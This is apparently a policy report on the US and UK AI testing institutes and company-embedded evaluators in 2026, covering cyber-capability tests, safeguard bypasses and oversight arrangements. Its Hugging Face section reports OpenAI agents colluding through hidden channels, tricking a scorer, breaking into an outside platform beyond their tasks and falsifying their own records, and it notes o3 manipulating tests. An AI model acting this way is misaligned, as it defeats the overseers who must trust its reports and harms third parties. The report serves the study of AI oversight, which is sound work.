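The British and American institutes tested the next important Chinese model together. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their first results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 in this round. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run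 any program on the target. The strongest American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They added that the simulation had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route that its designers had deliberately included. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

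An American agency can't delay a Chinese release, so these assessments could never have worked as intended in the evaluation-centered program. They still show a company choosing a model how weak its safeguards are, and they give network defenders some warning of what attackers will soon be able to download.

The center also gets outside help building tests. In February 2025 it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and tests for AI developers. The first result, a benchmark called DualChem, appeared in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered roughly half the questions accurately, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized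 that a question might have a harmful use. The government chose the subject, and Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. Twenty months is a long time to produce one benchmark when a model can look old after six, but the questions should be reusable.

### Has a test ever changed a release?

No public evidence shows that the institute's results delayed or stopped a model's release. The ChatGPT Agent repair shows that testing can improve a product, but no one had to withhold anything. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to selected organizations that were looking for security flaws, but there is no sign that the institute prompted that decision.

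The best opportunity came with the export-control directive of June 2026 on Mythos and Fable. Anthropic then suspended access to Fable, according to the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The institute's parent department imposed the restriction, but Transformer found that the institute was only peripherally involved. Its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it a few days before it went offline. But the decision resulted from a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the evaluations appear to have made little difference. Transformer reached the same conclusion about the government's decision to delay, and later approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

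This account rests partly on unnamed sources and other outlets' reporting, and Transformer hedged it. The institute might also have influence that the public can't see, since a company could postpone a launch after a bad result without either side announcing it. Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI's published documents on the three models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by its American counterpart. That is suggestive, but a company might be unable to mention the findings of a classified test.

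Still, there is so far no decision that the American tests changed, and it would take one to show that they have consequences. The underlying problem, according to Transformer, is that no one in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to the testers, and no one was in 2024 either.

### What the publication order stopped

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the article. According to the Journal's sources, the pause followed growing concern that people might misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could still test internally and share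 its findings with other agencies.

There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers might help an attacker, and a company may not yet have fixed the flaws the testers found. These are reasons to delay or edit particular reports, as the two institutes did in 2024 when they left out the UK's biology results, but they are weak reasons to stop publishing altogether.

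On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let the center publish where possible. He agreed that the National Security Agency should have a large role, but argued that open findings help other researchers. He cited the center's studies of DeepSeek as an example of what the public would lose.

The center kept publishing its studies of Chinese models after the June order. It completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The full report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so someone must have updated it just before publication. The Kimi K3 results followed six days later, and NIST lists an assessment of another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The text of the June order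 is not public, so nobody outside the government can tell whether it excluded foreign models from the start or officials lifted it for them within six weeks.

The center still publishes studies of Chinese models and guidance on testing methods, so the Associated Press report that ABC News ran in November was too broad in saying it had "stopped publishing its research". It has stopped reporting on American models for their own sake, but its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese company's model, gives scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as points of comparison. These include a measurement of an Anthropic model's hacking ability.

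Reports on American models had become scarce well before June. The last stand-alone reports in NIST's list on an American company's unreleased model appear to be those from the joint tests of late 2024. If so, the June order made an existing practice a rule. The institute published less about American models even as it gained more access to them.

The studies of Chinese models have narrowed too. The AI Action Plan directed the center to test these models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and the 2025 DeepSeek study covered censorship. The GLM-5.2 report has sections on capability, cyber skills, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, but none on censorship. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that deals with China, complained about the omission in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. He also asked why the administration had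 blocked the center's model reports, and requested an answer by 1 September.

Khanna's complaint shows how easily officials can change what the center reports without changing its mission statement. It doesn't show a retreat from the evaluation-centered program, since propaganda was never among the program's main concerns. If anything, the center's published work has moved closer to the program's original subject, dangerous capability.

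### A small budget and no director

Congress gives the institute $10 million a year, the same as in 2024, but the institute now has agreements with five companies instead of two. Transformer put its total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years.

The center has lost staff since the change of administration, but Transformer reported that many consider its technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Paul Christiano, one of the program's main designers, is still the center's head of AI safety, though safety no longer appears among its duties.

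Its leadership has been much less stable. In April 2026 the center hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer and Khanna both linked the removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Fall took over later that month and resigned in July. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) quotes a Commerce official saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had ousted Fall too. The department confirmed the resignation without giving a reason, so the evidence for an ouster is much weaker for Fall than for Burns.

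Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST three weeks earlier, also became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

Burns's removal probably did more damage than an ordinary vacancy would have. The people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them. If having worked for a company that falls out of favor can disqualify a candidate, the government will find it harder to recruit from that small group, and a director who takes the job has a reason not to displease the White House.

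Congress could make the center's position more secure. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in late June, would write the center's current work into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most the bill's sponsors could authorize under a House spending rule. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, move the center out of NIST, and put it in charge of licensing outside auditors. Companies would have to hire an auditor but not follow its recommendations. In June 2026, OpenAI, which had signed the 2024 letter asking Congress to authorize the institute, called for a stronger center.

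Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the smaller increase, the center could do something similar to what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". Neither bill would require a company to wait for a test result, but a statute would make the center harder to abolish or ignore.

### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that in October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal, and it would mean that Cairncross was already helping to manage the center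 when he helped to stop the reports in June. On 8 November the Associated Press gave a less specific account, citing two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement might politicize decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said the hope was that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy in the public's interest. There is no evidence so far that anyone has altered a result, but the fear has some basis because one of the center's new supervisors has already restricted what it can publish.

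The opposing argument is that moving closer to policymakers could bring the center prominence and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders nearer to the people who make AI policy. The events of June support this argument, because independence is of little use to testers if nobody consults them. The advisers who fought over Mythos and Fable had the president's attention, while the center, three levels down in the Commerce Department, did not.

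Much depends on what the center's leaders gain in return. A test can influence a decision privately, if the testers are present when officials make it, or publicly, because a company or a president who ignores a published warning may have to explain why. The center has lost some of its public influence and has not clearly gained private influence. The reported plan also moves only three people, so the staff who remain at NIST could end up with fewer senior colleagues and no additional funding.

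At the end of 2025 the institute had a narrower mission than at its founding and a small budget. It had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI and had published a major study of DeepSeek. As of December 2026, it has agreements with five American developers, has completed more than 40 evaluations, and has taken part in joint tests with the British. As far as anyone has reported, it has no permanent director, and the officials who oversee it have stopped its reports on American models. Its access and testing have grown, but it publishes less and its capacity has hardly changed. It has never had enforcement powers, and no rule has ever required developers to wait for its results before releasing a model.

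## The UK testing institute

The British institute has fared better than its American counterpart. It has more money, it still publishes its findings on American models, and ministers still want it to study whether people could lose control of an AI system. But it has no more power than the American institute to stop a release, so its record shows how much good evidence can achieve when no rule requires companies to act on it.

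### From safety to security

Peter Kyle presented the institute's new name, adopted in February 2025, as a better description of its existing work. According to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", which included weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and was instructed to test open and closed models from any country.

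"Always" was too strong, because the government's 2023 plans for the institute had included bias and misinformation among the risks it would explore. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the change a significant departure from that mandate. Kyle told Parliament that the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to other work in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

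The AI Security Institute kept its research on loss of control. Kyle's letter warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute still lists alignment, control (how to oversee a model that may be misaligned) and autonomy among its research areas. Autonomy includes whether a model can copy itself or evade attempts to control it. The institute also studies how AI influences people, so it didn't drop every social question when it dropped bias.

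In 2025 the UK institute's staff built a benchmark for early signs of self-replication. They also experimented with ways to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. This work is much closer to the 2023 research agenda than anything in the US institute's official duties.

### Money, staff and models

The institute's director, Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of that year. It has since tested at least Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and several Chinese models. In October 2026 the government announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that evaluations of the latest generation of models were under way, following work with developers and the US government.

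The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. The page with these figures mentions a December 2025 report, so the figures are no older than that. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

The UK institute's funding lead over the American institute is about to widen. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the October 2026 budget included an extra £120 million for the institute. That is nearly two years of funding at the earlier rate. Capacity is the strongest part of the case for continuity in the UK, though it is the weakest part in the US.

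### Testing Mythos and GPT-5.5

The institute uses two kinds of cyber test. The first is a set of 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks at four levels of difficulty. In each, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The tasks test separate skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code or breaking weak encryption.

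Real attackers have to combine many such skills, so the second kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, simulates the 32-step attack that the British and American institutes later used to test Kimi K3. The model starts without a password and has to find flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

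Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, though on average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

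The institute published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the expert-level scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. The institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported the results in the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

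| Test | Mythos Preview, first version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level flag tasks | 73%, later given as 68.6% | 71.4% | No figure given |
| The Last Ones, full attacks | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, full attacks | None | None | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about one time in five by chance. Its success on Cooling Tower is more informative, because no model had completed that range before. The earlier failures on Cooling Tower were limited reassurance, because both models got stuck in the ordinary office systems before they could attack the industrial ones.

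The institute's conclusion about Mythos Preview was as limited as its later one about Kimi K3, for the same reasons. The institute is now building ranges with active defenses.

### How fast the ability doubles

To measure the pace of progress, the institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a narrower set of cyber tests. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on their estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

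In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the best models' time horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied growth over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and the institute said it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun.

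The February figure is fairly solid. Leaving out any one model still gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks imply 4.2 months. The jump since then is much harder to measure because the tests are now too easy for the models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though the institute limited how much text it could process. Without that limit, the models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

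Still, there are signs that the tests measured something real. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that organizations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Some of the increase may come from victims looking harder for evidence of AI use, but a rise in attacks is consistent with the institute's results.

### No power to stop a release

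On 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) but pointed out that the institute "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate voluntarily, so nothing guarantees that the institute will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the company disagree about a model's safety. The committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of a legal right of access and of any power to restrict or halt a release.

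In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. More than two years after taking office, it has not produced the frontier AI bill. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a bill by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that a month later the government was still struggling to agree on how far its own rules should go.

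In October the government said it would look at how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses, perhaps under a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," which amounts to a scaling condition without legal force.

Then, in early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The objection is serious because most leading developers are American or Chinese, and a company that disliked British rules could sell elsewhere. But it applies much more strongly to a power to block releases than to a duty to report incidents. The present arrangement is also weak,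 because a company that could withhold its models from British customers could also withhold them from British testers.

Testers who depend on a company's goodwill might also be reluctant to embarrass it. The institute has shown little sign of this so far, for example in its work on GPT-5.5.

### Similar abilities, different releases

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available. The programmer Willison (2026) noted the contrast on the day the institute published its GPT-5.5 results, and the security expert Schneier (2026) did so two weeks later in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*.

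The contrast doesn't prove that either company chose badly. Anthropic controlled who could use its model, while a general release relies more on safeguards against misuse. A general release can be reasonable if those safeguards work, and the institute tests them too. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described safeguards as improving, but uneven across companies and possible to bypass in every system tested.

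The institute's testers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards too, and OpenAI responded with several updates. But The Decoder reported that a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. Under the program's original design, a release would have waited for that check. GPT-5.5 was already on sale when the institute published its findings, and OpenAI had no legal duty to withdraw it.

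The institute also had no official limit to compare the scores with. The first gap the Commons committee lists is that Britain has never defined which risks are acceptable. Ministers could therefore learn from a score of 71% that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, but not whether either model was too capable to release without further safeguards.

The published result may have weakened the case for restraint. Anthropic had expected rivals to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but GPT-5.5 arrived within weeks. The Decoder wrote that the results suggested either that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution or that a shortage of computing power explained the slow release. Because no single rule covered both companies, the scores mostly made Anthropic's restriction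 look pointless. Under a shared rule, they would have been a reason to restrict GPT-5.5 or to prove that its safeguards worked.

A restriction could have gained defenders only a few months anyway. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems, and the institute published its Mythos results with advice on how to start.

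The institute has more obvious influence on its own government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the next day he read from the letter to a committee of senior MPs. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called itself highly uncertain. The institute also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

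Burnham responded by announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and calling for an international agreement. He asked companies to be open about risks and offered, but did not require, independent evaluation by the institute. American testers would probably envy the institute's access to the head of government, but a week later Reynolds argued against a British law.

### The international network

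The network of national testing bodies that Britain helped launch has also dropped "safety" from its name. It was originally the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and by the end of 2025 it was the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont described the change as a commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven ways of understanding advanced AI.

The new purpose is narrower but useful. If two institutes get different scores from the same model, they need to know whether the software around it or the number of attempts caused the difference. The British institute's revised figures for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show how easily a score can change. But agreeing on how to measure a model does not determine what should happen when it scores too high.

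Burnham is taking that question to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He wants a "Manchester Compact" under which people can step in when AI goes wrong, developers report incidents quickly, and independent experts check how developers manage risks. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). These are still proposals, and no government has agreed to hold back a model under them.

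By the end of 2025 the British institute had tested more than 30 models and released its first public report on trends in AI abilities, and it was still researching loss of control. As of December 2026 it has early access to some of the strongest American models, the prime minister's attention and a promise of much more money, and it continues to publish test results that companies may find awkward. Companies still give it access voluntarily, and no British body, including the institute, has the legal power to hold back a frontier model until it has safeguards.

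## Independent evaluators inside the companies

Companies also let private organizations test their models. The best known are METR, the nonprofit that proposed responsible scaling policies in 2023, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine the people overseeing them. Until 2026, these groups mostly worked outside the companies and for short periods. By autumn 2026, some METR staff had desks at Anthropic, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

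### Testing by invitation

OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company said it had shared early and near-final versions of its o3 model with the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo and the firm Pattern Labs. The testers used their own methods, but OpenAI decided what they received and when. METR said it had relatively little time to test o3 and another model, o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

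Publication was also limited. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato, a METR employee, listed these omissions in an online discussion and said none had affected the conclusions.

METR got a closer look at Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It read unredacted drafts of the company's argument that two Claude models were very unlikely to sabotage anything important, then asked for further evidence. This let METR check the company's reasoning as well as the models. Early in 2026, it did a similar exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the companies' most capable internal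 models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But the companies approved what METR disclosed, and any of them could have quietly dropped out.

Most outside testing still came at the end of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons that is too late. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, which nobody can judge by testing a model. And a model may recognize that it is being tested.

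### The breach of Hugging Face

Apollo had a recent example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased internal model, so a test of the final product could not have given any warning.

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work at its offices for a total of six days. Their findings came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

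METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and the attack grew out of that effort. About 700 joined the attack, although they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seemed more interested in how the scorer worked than in the answers.

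Agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. In a shorter summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scorer.

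This is a remarkable amount for outsiders to learn in six days, and it is hard to imagine a company volunteering all of it. But the investigation covered only seven agreed questions about how the agents behaved. It did not cover:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the security damage went;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good;
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

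OpenAI had already given reasons to ask about a pattern. It had said that agents were using unauthorized message boards in training from May, and that they went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, the end date it had chosen for the period under investigation. A public inspector would probably have started with the excluded questions, since they concern whether OpenAI could control its models then and whether it can now.

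METR couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers as well. METR also couldn't retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems. On its first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a much fuller set of 1,196, which led METR to revise its report substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for providing this access, but METR could not have required it to do so.

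There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them.

METR wrote in a footnote that it had been "consciously aware" that its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this limitation, which any evaluator that needs another invitation will share.

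California sued OpenAI over the breach in November, the Los Angeles Times reported. By then, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain their models.

### What Anthropic offered

In September 2026, Amodei promised independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise. An accord with the White House that month committed companies to using outside auditors or evaluators.

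Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first result on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

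METR's first major publication after the announcement was based on work that had begun in August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

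Access to Anthropic's private report let METR make an argument that nobody outside the company could have made from the public version alone. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic said the factor was plausibly already above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

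But readers can't check METR's argument very well either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything not already public, a much broader right than the one it described in October, which covered only narrow categories. The most likely explanation is that METR had agreed to the older terms in August. If so, METR's next report will be a better test of the new terms.

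### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced agreements for Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the AI research organization Goodfire to work inside the company. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo has the larger of the two projects whose terms are best known. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine training and internal use as well as formal tests. The unauthorized message boards had appeared in training two months before the attack, so someone with this assignment might have noticed them in time.

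Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get any access beyond what it has already agreed to. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it will report which requests OpenAI refused.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was one of those. If Transluce had been at OpenAI in June under these terms and had seen the agents conspiring, it could not have published its findings about that model. It could have told the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. That is better than telling only the managers responsible, but the public would still have to rely on the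 committee.

Critics thought OpenAI had offered much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but agreed that they fell short of the pledge.

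| Arrangement | Who chooses the scope | Who may redact or delay | Who pays | Who can end the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests before release, to 2025 | The company chose the models and dates; METR chose its methods | The company had a say; METR's GPT-5 report left some material out | METR's donors; companies gave free use of models | The company, by not sharing its next model |
| METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | They agreed on seven questions; OpenAI set the dates | OpenAI, for anything non-public except the basic scope and terms | METR's donors; OpenAI gave free use of models | OpenAI, which issued each invitation |
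| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices, using tools Anthropic provides | Anthropic, in set categories, without a veto | METR's donors; Anthropic provides equipment and offices | Anthropic, which granted the access voluntarily |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | They agreed on the scope; OpenAI decides on anything extra | OpenAI, for non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | It lapses after six weeks; the terms of a follow-up are not settled |

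METR looks more independent in the payment column than in the others. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. Its funders include the UK institute. But METR isn't entirely independent of the companies, because it accepts free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 during the six days at OpenAI.

Much more money is going into an arrangement in which the AI company pays its evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would average at least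 $200 million a year, 40 times the roughly $5 million that METR (2025) thought each of its main lines of work could use well in 2026. An evaluator paid this way may do excellent work, but it has more to lose from a finding its client dislikes.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

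The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee might break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something it ought to know. Either way, OpenAI decided what employees could share and whether someone had broken the rule. An employee who read about the case in October and then saw Apollo's terms in November might reasonably decide to say nothing. Employees would have much less to fear if a public inspector had a legal right to question them and the law protected those who answered.

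### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likened METR's team to the resident examiners that regulators station at the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, since both groups sit among the employees, read internal documents, and learn about problems before outsiders do.

Independent AI evaluators lack a bank examiner's authority. A bank can't choose its examiner, narrow the questions, or send the examiner home, and the regulator can order changes and impose penalties. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. Gyges also thought METR was too small for the job and too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant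 with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

Gyges went further and wrote in September that the plan looked like an attempt to evade oversight. METR later disagreed publicly with Anthropic about its warning threshold, which a company seeking a compliant evaluator would not have wanted. The objection about authority still stands, though, because nothing obliged Anthropic to act on METR's findings.

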